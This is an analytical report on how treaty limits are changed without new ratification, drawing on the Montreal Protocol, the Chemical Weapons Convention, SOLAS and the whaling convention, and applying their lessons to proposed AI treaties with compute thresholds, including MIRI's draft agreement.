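In practice the last step takes about eight months, because the notice goes out some weeks after the meeting. The first adjustments, adopted on 29 June 1990, took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Those adopted on 7 December 1995 took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Including the notice period before the meeting, the whole process takes about 14 months. If the largest AI training runs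 keep growing fivefold a year, they will grow about 6.5-fold in 14 months and 625-fold between assessments four years apart. An AI treaty that copied this procedure would therefore need much shorter intervals between assessments.

The parties can also change how they count chemicals. A country's total is the sum of each chemical's amount multiplied by its ozone-depleting potential, a measure of how much damage it does. If the parties raise that figure for one chemical, a country that makes it will have a higher total even if its output stays the same. New rules for counting training compute under the EU's AI Act could similarly raise a model's total without any change in its training.

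### A vote held in reserve

Under the original 1987 text, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. Industrialised countries consumed most of these chemicals, so a few large consumers could block a change that nearly everyone else wanted. The London Amendment, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990), replaced this condition with the two separate majorities.

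Suppose 150 parties vote, 110 of them developing countries and 40 developed. A proposal needs 100 votes, including at least 56 from developing countries and 21 from developed countries. No single country can veto it, but 20 developed countries can block it, although they make up only 13% of the voters. Developing countries need 51 votes to block it, which is enough to deny the proposal a two-thirds majority.

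An AI treaty that weighted votes by computing power would resemble the 1987 rule. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of AI supercomputer performance, so it could block any change alone. Under the 1990 rule, the United States and China could both be outvoted on how large a model their own companies may train. That rule would protect other countries better, but it might keep those two from joining.

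The parties appear never to have needed the fallback vote. They adjusted limits at seven meetings, in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Recent International Developments in Saving the Ozone Layer* quotes President George W. Bush describing the 2007 agreement as a consensus of developed and developing nations. The possibility of a vote may still have helped, since a country that expects to lose one has a reason to compromise.

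Adjustments can also loosen a rule. Developed countries may use a small amount of certain chemicals until 2030. At first, they could use them only to service existing refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment. The 2018 adjustment, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/2*, added fire-protection equipment, rocket engines and the treatment of burns to the permitted uses without changing the permitted amount.

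### What still needs ratification

An adjustment can change the limits only for chemicals already on the treaty's lists. To control a new one, the parties must adopt an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The 1987 text appeared to let a two-thirds majority of the parties voting add chemicals too, but the London Amendment deleted that clause. Governments therefore gave up some control over how strict the treaty is, but not over which chemicals it covers.

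| | Adjustment | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What it can change | Limits, dates and counting factors for listed chemicals | The list itself, and the treaty's other rules |
| Whom it binds | All parties | States that ratify it |
| When it takes effect | Normally six months after notice | After enough states ratify |
| Number of meetings that adopted one, 1990–2018 | Seven | Five |

Amendments can be slow even when they are uncontroversial. In December 1999, the parties agreed on the Beijing Amendment, which added the chemical bromochloromethane. It came into force only in 2002, according to UNEP's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2003).

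The treaty requires parties to ban trade in controlled chemicals with countries that have not joined. Since the London Amendment, a country that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical. A country can still refuse an amendment, but it may lose suppliers and customers by doing so.

### The 2007 adjustment on HCFCs

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. They harm the ozone layer less than CFCs do, but still harm it, and in September 2007 the parties agreed to phase them out faster. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/6* contains the new schedule, and EFCTC, a European industry body, has compared it with the old one. The largest changes were for developing countries.

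| Rule for developing countries | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Base level | 2015 | Average of 2009 and 2010 |
| Freeze at the base level | 2016 | 2013 |
| Cuts before the final phase-out | None | 10% by 2015, 35% by 2020, 67.5% by 2025, 97.5% by 2030 |
| Final phase-out | 2040 | 2040 |

The final date did not change, but the amount a country could use before then fell. The old rules allowed a developing country a total of 24 times its base level from 2016 to 2039. The new rules allow about 8.7 times, or 36% as much. The real reduction was larger in countries where HCFC use was growing, because the new rules calculated the base level from earlier years, when their use was lower.

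Developed countries had less to give up. Their required cut for 2010 rose from 65% to 75%, and their later steps stayed the same. The change had little effect on EU countries, according to EFCTC, because EU law already banned the sale and use of newly made HCFCs from 2010. Developed countries also promised that the treaty's fund for poorer states would be "stable and sufficient" to cover the agreed extra costs. Governments adopted the change at a week-long meeting, and EFCTC expected it to take effect before June 2008. No parliament had to approve it as a treaty change, though governments still had to apply it at home.

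### The 2016 amendment on HFCs

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), another replacement, do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 their use was growing by 10–15% a year. HFCs were not on the treaty's lists, so the parties could control them only by amendment.

The negotiations took seven years and ended in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The amendment needed 20 ratifications and came into force on 1 January 2019. Most developed countries had to cut HFC consumption to 90% of their base level that year and to 60% in 2024, and must reach 15% in 2036. Developing countries start later, in 2024 or 2028, and must cut consumption by 80% or 85% by the mid-2040s.

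Ten years after Kigali, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The other 22 have no duty to limit HFCs. The amendment has still worked fairly well so far. The Secretariat reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year.

Now that HFCs are on the list, the parties can tighten the limits on them by adjustment, and any such change will bind every state that has ratified the Kigali Amendment. A government that ratifies the amendment therefore accepts both the current schedule and a procedure for tightening it.

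### What American courts will enforce

A new limit can bind a country under international law without being enforceable in its own courts. The D.C. Circuit, a US federal appeals court that hears many challenges to regulations, dealt with this problem in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The case concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that developed countries had to stop producing and consuming by 2005, except for critical uses approved by the parties to the Protocol.

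For 2005, the parties allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for critical uses, with at most 7,659 tonnes from new production and the rest from stocks. The parties also decided that each country should take its available stocks into account. The EPA permitted the full 7,659 tonnes of new production, although the evidence suggested that stocks were at least as large as the whole allowance. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued the EPA, arguing that the decision was law and that the EPA had broken its terms.

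The court disagreed. It reasoned that if such decisions were law, Congress would have either "delegated lawmaking authority to an international body" or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. The court avoided ruling on whether the Constitution permits this by reading the decisions as political commitments, which governments enforce through negotiation.

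The court's opinion offers an analogy. Suppose the United States ratifies a treaty with Germany and France to save fuel, and the three countries' representatives later agree on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour. Nobody would think that American drivers had to obey it. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a comment by an international lawyer, noted that other lawyers were especially taken with the court's remarks about delegation.

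Both sides agreed that the decision at issue concerned exemptions and was not an adjustment. The ruling therefore does not settle whether American courts would enforce an adjustment. Judge Harry Edwards, who agreed with the result, wrote separately to stress how narrow the ruling was. Adjustments have a stronger claim to enforcement because Article 2(9) makes them binding on all parties, whereas the treaty has no such provision for the conditions attached to exemptions. Congress also defined the Protocol in the Clean Air Act to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties thereto".

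But the constitutional worry also applies to adjustments, perhaps with more force, because they change the treaty's own numbers. Congress has been cautious. When it told the EPA to phase out methyl bromide, it tied the schedule to the Protocol as it stood on 21 October 1998 and did not allow a stricter one, so a later adjustment could not automatically tighten the American rule.

An AI treaty with adjustable thresholds would raise the same doubts if the United States joined. It would be safer for Congress to tell an agency to consider each new threshold and put it into a regulation, which courts could then enforce. This would add months, and a reluctant administration could delay it further.

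### Which conditions an AI treaty would meet

Writers on AI governance often cite the Protocol as a precedent. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes concentrating the most advanced AI research in one international body and banning it elsewhere, points to the world's switch from CFCs to HFCs. *The Architecture of the Threshold*, a forum post by alexbaxter1, proposes a treaty modelled on the Protocol that would set a verifiable cap on the size of training runs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Protocol's success to alternative technologies, economic help for poorer countries and clear scientific agreement on the risks, but warns that AI moves faster, involves more diverse actors and has more immediate effects on competition.

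The best argument for the comparison is that a few producers dominate both industries. A small number of chemical companies made most CFCs, so governments knew whom to regulate. Large training runs need advanced chips, which alexbaxter1 argues are physical, expensive and made in few places, so a limit on these runs would affect few companies at first. But while making CFCs always requires a chemical plant, AI developers can manage with fewer chips as their methods improve.

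The parties to the Protocol also agreed on which direction the limits should move. Its preamble names the elimination of the chemicals as the ultimate objective, so delegates argued mainly about how fast to get there. For AI, the direction is disputed, though a treaty could settle this by stating its purpose. If that purpose were to prevent a certain capability, later meetings would need to decide only how far to lower the threshold.

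Parties to an AI treaty would still lack a stable unit. A tonne of a given CFC does about as much damage today as it did in 1987, while a FLOP of training compute achieves more each year. The treaty could borrow the idea of ozone-depleting potential by multiplying training compute by a factor for algorithmic efficiency, which the parties would update. But Anson Ho's range for the yearly gain is so wide that after two years the factor could be anywhere from 4 to 2,500, and each delegation could find an estimate that suited its companies.

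The Protocol also differs from AI rules in how compliance can be checked. Countries report how much of each chemical they produce, import and export, and scientists can compare these reports with measurements of the air. This check is imperfect, but it can reveal discrepancies. The Ozone Secretariat reported that in November 2026 the parties were still discussing a gap between reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, an especially strong greenhouse gas. A secret training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere, so inspectors would have to look for chips, data centres and power use.

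Substitutes may be the hardest condition to meet. Du Pont, a leading CFC maker, had argued for years that alternatives were technically impossible, but *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) reports that the company announced it had developed some shortly after governments signed the Protocol. Refrigerator buyers did not care which chemical kept their food cold. With advanced AI, companies and armies may want the same capability that makes a system dangerous. Narrower or better-protected systems could replace such a system for many purposes, but probably not for a government that wants a military advantage.

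The MAGIC proposal describes HFCs as safer substitutes, which was true for the ozone layer, but their effect on the climate later forced the parties to negotiate the Kigali Amendment. A limit on training compute could similarly push AI developers towards post-training, or towards letting models compute for longer when answering. If the treaty listed only training compute, controlling these other uses would need ratification, just as adding a new chemical does. Drafters could reduce this problem by listing several uses of compute from the start, even if the first limits on some of them were loose.

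Money was essential to the bargain with poorer countries. The London Amendment created the Multilateral Fund to pay their agreed extra costs, and recognised that their ability to comply would depend on this help. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029. *The AI Risk Spectrum* suggests that economic arrangements could also ease fears that AI safety measures would disadvantage some countries or companies. For countries without frontier developers, that might mean access to AI services or computing power. Such access would help the United States or China less, since their companies would be giving up the largest training runs.

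The forum essay *Governing the unprecedented climate lessons to AI safety* praises governments for negotiating the Protocol within two years. That speed makes the precedent attractive but also hard to copy, because even two years would be slow for an AI threshold, and states would still have to ratify the result.

Some proposals for AI governance start with a broad framework convention and add detailed protocols later. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several of them. In one, Maas and Villalobos argue that separate treaties on each issue could leave the law fragmented. In another, Cass-Beggs and others list nine possible protocols. The ozone treaties follow this pattern, with the Vienna Convention of 1985 as the framework and the Montreal Protocol as the detailed agreement. The Protocol's adjustment procedure adds a third level, at which the parties can change a number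 without a new treaty. An AI convention without this third level would need a round of ratification for every new compute threshold. The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which required ratification, took over two years to come into force after negotiations ended.

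## Treaties that let states object, and what remains of consent

Under the Montreal Protocol, a state that opposes an adjustment must accept it or leave the treaty. Few treaties go that far. Some treaties let a change take effect without ratification but give each state time to object. Depending on the treaty, an objection may send the change to a vote, block it if enough other states also object, or exempt only the state that objected.

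### The ordinary rule

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the default rules for amending a treaty. Under Article 39, the parties may amend a treaty by agreement. Article 40 gives every party the right to help negotiate the amendment and to join it, but the amendment does not bind a party that stays out. The old text still governs relations between a state that accepted the amendment and one that did not.

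Suppose 100 states have ratified a treaty that bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and 60 of them accept an amendment lowering the limit to 10^25. Companies in the other 40 can still train models up to the old limit. The 60 owe the stricter limit only to one another, so each state has a reason to wait and let others go first. In *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, Helfer (2007) calls this kind of problem a "participation deficit". Even a state that negotiated a treaty and voted for it can decline to ratify it, and can hold out for concessions or benefit from other states' restraint.

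Both articles are defaults that a treaty can replace with its own procedure, as treaties on chemical weapons, ship safety and whaling have done in different ways.

### Novichok agents and the 90-day objection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an Annex on Chemicals with three lists, called schedules, of substances that states must declare and open to inspection. *Article XV* provides a slow and a quick way to change the convention. The slow way is an ordinary amendment, which fails if any state votes against it and takes effect only after every state that voted for it has ratified it. The quick way is for administrative and technical changes to the annexes, and it covers every change to the schedules. It cannot be used for some sensitive subjects, including the rules for challenge inspections, which one state can demand on another's territory.

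1. A state sends its proposal to the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who evaluates it within 60 days.
2. The OPCW's Executive Council, a smaller group of member states, recommends adoption or rejection within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. The recommendation stands unless a state objects within another 90 days.
4. If any state objects, the conference of all the parties decides, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority.
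5. An approved change normally binds every party 180 days after the official notice.

An objection therefore leads to a vote but does not exempt the state that objected. The parties first used the procedure to change the schedules after an attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018 with a nerve agent that the schedules did not list. The agent, one of the Novichok group developed by the Soviet Union, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. A second exposure nearby in June killed one person.

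*Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes what followed. In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals. About six weeks later, Russia, which denied British accusations over the attack, proposed five additions of its own. The Council recommended the first proposal by consensus in January 2019, though Russia dissociated itself from the decision. In February, the Council voted to reject the Russian proposal, largely because OPCW staff thought one of the five additions did not meet the criteria. On 9 April, Russia objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, so both proposals went to the conference.

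Russia then revised its package. In November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals together by consensus. Kimball writes in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* that Russia changed its position once other states accepted its proposal. The new listings took effect on 7 June 2020, according to Costanzi Research.

If nobody had objected, the first proposal would have taken effect in about October 2019, a year after its submission. The objections added about eight months but gave Russia a reason to bargain, and it eventually supported a rule it had opposed. Such a delay might be a problem for an AI treaty. If the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, they would grow about 14-fold in the 20 months from the first proposal to the new rule.

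Domestic law can delay changes further. Canada was one of the proposers, but the changes did not enter into force for Canada until 5 February 2021, according to the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023).

The new lists also went out of date almost immediately. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was not itself on any schedule. Using it as a weapon was still illegal, because the convention bans any toxic chemical intended for hostile purposes, listed or not. Kelle recommends that the parties reaffirm this general ban. An AI treaty could likewise use a compute threshold to set which training runs developers must report, and separately ban a described capability at any level of compute. The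 ban would then still apply to a developer who avoided the reporting duty by staying under the threshold.

### Ship safety and the meaning of silence

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) sets standards for fire protection, lifeboats and other aspects of ship safety. Under the 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973. None received enough acceptances, according to IMO's *Conventions*.

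Few governments opposed better lifeboats, but many never completed the formal steps to accept the amendments. The number of acceptances required also grew as more states joined. In 1974 governments put all six sets of amendments into a new convention, which came into force in May 1980, so standards agreed in 1966 took 14 years to take effect.

Under the 1974 convention, a government's silence on a technical amendment came to count as consent instead of refusal, a procedure called tacit acceptance. Under Article VIII, reproduced in i-law's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1974, as Amended*, an IMO committee open to all parties adopts the amendment by a two-thirds vote. Governments then normally have two years to object, though the committee can shorten this to one. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make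 up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for every party that has not objected.

IMO says that amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months, but some take much longer, such as those adopted in May 2016, which took effect in January 2020. i-law lists more than 50 sets of amendments that were adopted between 1981 and 2018 and came into force, and notes only one objection, by the United Kingdom in 1993.

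Objections may be rare partly because they can disadvantage the objecting country's ships. Ships carry certificates showing that they meet the standards, and foreign ports normally accept them. Under one clause, if a government opts out of an amendment, other parties no longer have to accept its ships' certificates on that subject. A shipowner gains little from a weaker rule at home if foreign ports may detain the ship. France thought the clause contrary to international law and entered a reservation against it.

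SOLAS also lets a government exempt itself from an amendment for up to a year after the amendment takes effect, or longer if the committee agrees. Other states must still honour that government's certificates. This suits a government that accepts the new standard but needs time to apply it.

### The whaling ban and its exits

The whaling convention of 1946 makes it easier to opt out. Its Schedule contains catch limits, seasons and other rules, which the International Whaling Commission can change with three-quarters of the votes cast. Article V gives governments 90 days to object to a change (Centre for International Law, *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling*, 1946). If one does, the others get at least another 90 days to decide whether to object too. The change then binds every government except those that objected, however many object.

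On 23 July 1982 the Commission voted to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 seasons. The vote was 25 to 7 with five abstentions, according to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*. The proposal needed 24 of the 32 votes cast. Japan, the Soviet Union, Norway, Iceland, South Korea, Peru and Brazil voted against it.

A state that voted against the ban was still bound by it unless it objected in time. The treaty record *Amendments to the Schedule to the International Convention* shows that Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union did so. The ban became binding on all other parties, including Brazil, South Korea and Iceland, on 3 February 1983.

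Peru withdrew its objection in July 1983. In return, it kept most of its whaling quota for the next two years, according to a newspaper report from the time in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. Japan withdrew its objection in stages in 1987 and 1988, after the United States threatened to restrict Japanese fishing in American waters. Norway and Russia never withdrew their objections.

States also avoided the whaling ban in other ways. Article VIII lets a government issue its own permits to kill whales for research, in whatever numbers it thinks fit. Japan used such permits until it left the convention in 2019, according to NOAA Fisheries' *International Whaling Commission*, and now hunts whales commercially. Iceland killed about 90 whales a year under research permits from 1986 to 1989 and left the convention in 1992, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial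 Whaling* (2024). It rejoined in 2002 with a reservation against the ban, which gave it the exemption it had not claimed twenty years earlier. Sweden formally objected to the reservation, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, but Iceland resumed commercial whaling.

Still, most of the countries the ban targeted have stopped commercial whaling. Only Japan, Norway and Iceland have hunted whales commercially since the late 1980s, according to Mongabay (2026). The Commission now has 88 members, though it cannot enforce its rules. In September 2026 Iceland's government was planning its own ban, according to Reuters' *Iceland to Push Whaling Ban, Leaving Norway and Japan Isolated* (2026).

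The table compares the three procedures. The last column assumes that the largest AI training runs grow fivefold a year.

| Procedure | Effect of one objection | What stops the change for everyone | Time from adoption to effect | Growth of largest runs in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, annexes | Moves the decision to the conference | Failure to win two-thirds there | About 6 months after the conference's vote | 2.2-fold |
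| Ship safety, technical rules | Exempts the objector | Objections from over a third of parties, or from half of world tonnage | Usually 18–24 months | 11- to 25-fold |
| Whaling, Schedule | Exempts the objector | Nothing, once three-quarters have voted for it | About 6 months in 1982–83 | 2.2-fold |

### Is agreement to a procedure consent?

These states chose to accept such procedures. Before ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government and its parliament can read in Article XV that the list of chemicals may grow. In a passage that Helfer quotes, the legal scholar Oona Hathaway sets out the argument, without necessarily endorsing it, that such a state knowingly joins a process that will change its obligations over time. People who join a company's board or a trade union also agree that they may be outvoted, and few would say the resulting decisions were imposed on them.

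The strongest part of the argument is that a state gets something in return for accepting limits it may dislike. Other states accept them too, and none could credibly promise to do so if each could reject every later change. Requiring fresh consent also gives great power to whichever state wants the change least. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman calls the commitment to consent "a major problem for today's international legal system" (quoted in Krisch 2014, *The Decay of Consent*). Krisch has some sympathy for such arguments but finds them one-sided because they neglect the question of who should decide.

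Christian Tomuschat, another international lawyer, rejects the idea of consent in advance. He argues that accepting a voting rule is not the same as accepting whatever the majority later decides, and that treating it as such is "a pure legal fiction". In the preamble to the whaling convention, for example, governments said they wanted to conserve whales and so "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". The Commission later used its power over catch limits to shut the industry down. A legislator who read the whole treaty before approving it in the late 1940s might not have expected that.

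Ratification also gives parliaments a say, which these procedures largely remove. When a technical body lowers a limit, diplomats vote on the change. Under tacit acceptance, a state can become bound because an official missed a deadline, so its silence is poor evidence that anyone agreed. Helfer notes that governments protested loudly in the 1980s when UN officials suggested that some treaties might take effect automatically for every state that did not vote against them or opt out. In *NRDC v. EPA*, American judges raised a similar concern about lawmaking by international bodies.

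Helfer's own, more practical objection is that international law has no police force, so a state that never accepted a rule may ignore it. Procedures that bind unwilling states reduce the participation deficit but can increase what Helfer calls the "compliance deficit". A rule can still bind everyone and work if the circumstances make compliance each state's best choice. Ship safety comes close to this, since a ship that fails the common standard may lose access to ports. An AI limit would not have this advantage by default, because the state that breaks it may gain the strongest models.

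An intermediate view is that consent in advance is real when the treaty restricts what can change. A parliament that ratifies a limit of 10^26 FLOP, knowing that a technical body can lower it to 10^25 but no further, can debate the worst case before it votes. If the body can choose any number, the parliament is mostly consenting to let the body decide. EU law applies a similar principle to delegated acts.

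This middle view is the most useful for drafters, but it has a drawback that is particularly serious for AI. Suppose a treaty aims to keep a fixed capability out of reach and lets a body lower the limit from 10^26 FLOP to no less than 10^24. If the compute needed for that capability falls threefold a year, the body reaches the floor in just over four years. At Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold, it takes two years, and Ho's whole range gives 14 months to six and a half years. After that, the parties need a new round of ratification to lower the limit further. A lower floor would postpone this, but parliaments would have to approve in advance a limit that might cover hundreds of today's models.

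### What each safeguard protects

The procedures protect states in different ways, and a drafter can combine them.

| Safeguard | Example | What it prevents | Weakness in an AI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded subject | The articles of SOLAS change only by active acceptance | Changes of a kind that no parliament considered | Parties may dispute what counts as technical |
| One-way direction | None of the three treaties has this rule | Movement in the direction a state fears | Parties cannot correct a mistake without ratification |
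| Supermajority | Three-quarters of votes for whaling rules | Changes by a narrow majority | It also makes a bad limit hard to undo |
| Opt-out | Whaling and SOLAS | Being bound by a particular change | One objector may defeat the purpose |
| Withdrawal | Whaling: notice by 1 January, exit on 30 June | Being trapped in the treaty | The state escapes inspections as well as limits |

A limit on what can be changed works best if it is easy to check. The whaling convention requires changes to rest on scientific findings, but names no court or panel to decide whether a change meets that test. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the conference that votes on a disputed change also decides whether the change is technical. Because the majority applies the test to itself, the test gives little protection to states that fear being outvoted. A numerical floor leaves less to argue about, provided the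 treaty also fixes how to count compute. The whaling convention also forbids the Commission to allocate quotas to particular ships or to restrict their nationality. This rule is worth copying, because a similar clause could stop an AI body from setting a lower limit for one country's companies.

A one-way rule would suit a treaty meant to prevent a fixed capability. A state that gave up large training runs would know that its rivals could not later vote to raise the limit. A supermajority requirement can have nearly the same effect once a strict limit is in place. Ending the whaling ban would take three-quarters of the votes, and in 2026 the ban's opponents could not pass even a resolution. Kessler (2026) reports in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* that a proposal from Antigua and Barbuda to open the way to commercial whaling again was dropped on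 the last day of the Commission's meeting.

Opt-outs are the safeguard that follows the Vienna Convention's rule most closely, and they make it easier for cautious states to join. Whether an AI treaty can safely allow them depends on the danger it is meant to prevent.

### When one state in five opts out

Suppose only five states can train frontier models, defined here as models that need more than 10^25 FLOP. A treaty caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP, and the parties vote to lower the cap to 10^25. Four states accept the change and the fifth opts out. Before the change, companies in each state carried out four runs a year that used between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. For illustration, assume each of these runs has an independent 1% chance of causing a serious accident.

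| Outcome | Runs a year above the new limit | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|---|
| The old limit stays | 20 | 18% |
| All five accept | 0 | 0% |
| One opts out, and no runs move there | 4 | 4% |
| One opts out, and half of the other 16 runs move there | 12 | 11% |
| One opts out, and all 16 move there | 20 | 18% |

If each training run adds separately to the danger and companies stay where they are, the limit removes almost four-fifths of the risk despite the opt-out. The whaling ban works this way, because a whale that Brazil or South Korea leaves alone stays alive whatever Norway does. But AI companies can rent computing power abroad, so the treaty would also have to stop them from moving their training runs to the state that opted out.

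The result is much worse if a single model is enough to cause the harm. Suppose the new limit is meant to keep anyone from building a model that can design a pandemic virus, because criminals would eventually steal a copy. Four runs a year in one state may be about as likely to produce such a model as 20 runs a year across five states. The limit then delays the model only by as long as that state trails the leaders, and not at all if that state was already ahead.

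An opt-out also puts pressure on the other four governments to object, because their companies have stopped at 10^25 while a rival continues to 10^26. The extra 90 days in the whaling convention would give them time to do so. All four could end up objecting, one after another, even if all five governments would have preferred a common limit.

Banning opt-outs doesn't guarantee a better result, because the fifth state might leave the treaty. A state that opts out still has to respect the 10^26 limit and admit inspectors, while one that withdraws can secretly train models of any size.

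Drafters could follow SOLAS and put a state that exempts itself at a disadvantage. The four states could refuse to sell chips to the fifth, or ban models trained above the lower limit from their markets. This might work against a country that imports its chips, but it would do little against the United States, which has most of the world's AI supercomputer performance. Drafters could also bring the lower limit into force only if none of the five states objects, which would protect the four from being undercut but give each state a veto.

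For a limit on dangerous capabilities, the chemical weapons procedure is a better starting point than the whaling one, because an objection leads to a decision that binds everyone. A treaty could also borrow SOLAS's temporary exemption, shortened to a few months, for a state that needs time to change its laws. A determined state could still withdraw, so the treaty would need a long notice period, with inspections continuing until that period ended.

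## Proposed AI treaties whose limits a technical body could change

No government has signed an AI treaty with a compute limit, but researchers and campaigners have drafted several. The most detailed comes from MIRI, which wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban large training runs until developers know how to build such systems safely, which could take decades. MIRI's *Summary* proposed the same plan again in May 2026. The draft's compute limits are initial guesses, and a technical body could change them without new ratification.

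### The limits and why they would fall

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The state reports the run in advance, with its code and data; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, for further training of a model older than the treaty | Banned |

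The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. By the drafters' count, between 50 and 100 models had passed that level by mid-2025. People could keep using those models. The technical body could allow training runs above the limit for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

States would have to put every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared and monitored facility to make the ban enforceable. Sixteen H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

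Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the drafters set the thresholds low partly to allow for such gains before the treaty takes effect, which they expect to happen one or two years after they wrote it. They also think recent data show a decline much faster than threefold a year.

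Once the treaty is in force, Scher and colleagues would rather stop these gains than lower the limit to match them. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and monitored runs may use only techniques on an approved list. The limit could stay where it was if the research ban worked perfectly, but it would have to fall if researchers kept making progress in secret or outside the coalition. A single invention can greatly reduce the compute needed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years' progress.

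### Two states with a veto

The draft creates an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. At first, the Council's only members are the United States and China. The Council appoints a Director-General to lead the Technical Body for four years. The draft provides two ways to change a limit.

1. In the ordinary procedure, the technical body changes the limit, and either Council member can veto the change.
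2. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change the limit immediately. The new limit lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, which takes the agreement of both members.

The draft is somewhat unclear about the ordinary procedure. One article lets the technical body "modify" the limits, while another has it "propose" changes. The difference matters if one of the two governments stays silent, because silence would let a modification stand but might not be enough to adopt a proposal. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text, admits that its drafters are not well versed in international law, and negotiators would presumably settle such points.

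Scher and colleagues present the consensus requirement as protection against short-term pressure to relax the rules. It stops any one government from raising the limit alone. But a government that wants looser rules only has to veto each reduction, because rising efficiency allows more dangerous models under a fixed limit. It can also end an emergency reduction by withholding approval for 30 days, after which its companies can return to the old limit.

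### Contesting a change, or leaving

States outside the Council have no vote on the limits. They can suggest amendments, which the Council need not adopt, and attend a review conference every three years. The Council may invite some of them to its discussions. Even an amendment to the main text takes effect for everyone once the Council's members agree. Under the Montreal Protocol, a party can at least vote against an adjustment.

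The draft's dispute procedure is mainly for complaints that another state is breaking the rules. The accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days, and the Council rules on whatever remains unresolved. A state might use this procedure to try to challenge a new limit, but its appeal would go to the two governments that had let the limit stand.

A state can withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. During that year it must give up or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, under the coalition's supervision. After leaving, it remains exposed to what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres and are meant as a last resort. Under most treaties, a state unhappy with a new limit could escape it by leaving,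 but here it can't.

### Three years of a falling limit

The research ban could fail, and efficiency could keep improving threefold a year. If the technical body lowered the limit to match, the size of cluster that inspectors must watch would shrink at the same rate, as Scher and colleagues point out. The costs below start from the drafters' estimate of about $1 million for a run of 10^24 FLOP and assume that chip prices don't fall.

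| Years after the start | Ban begins at | Cost of a run that size | Time needed on 16 H100s | Clusters to monitor, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | $1,000,000 | 730 days | Above 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | $330,000 | 243 days | Above 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | $110,000 | 81 days | Above 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | $37,000 | 27 days | Above 0.6 |

A company that usually trains models with 5 × 10^23 FLOP could legally continue at ratification with the inspectors' approval, but the ban would cover its training runs after about eight months. It would cover a university laboratory's runs of 10^23 FLOP after a little over two years, and another group's runs of 2 × 10^22 FLOP between three and four years after ratification.

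If the technical body lowered the monitored range in step, the range would begin at 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP after three years, which one H100 can perform in about four days. A student could have run an experiment of that size on a single rented chip without permission when the treaty began, but would now have to wait for American and Chinese inspectors to approve it.

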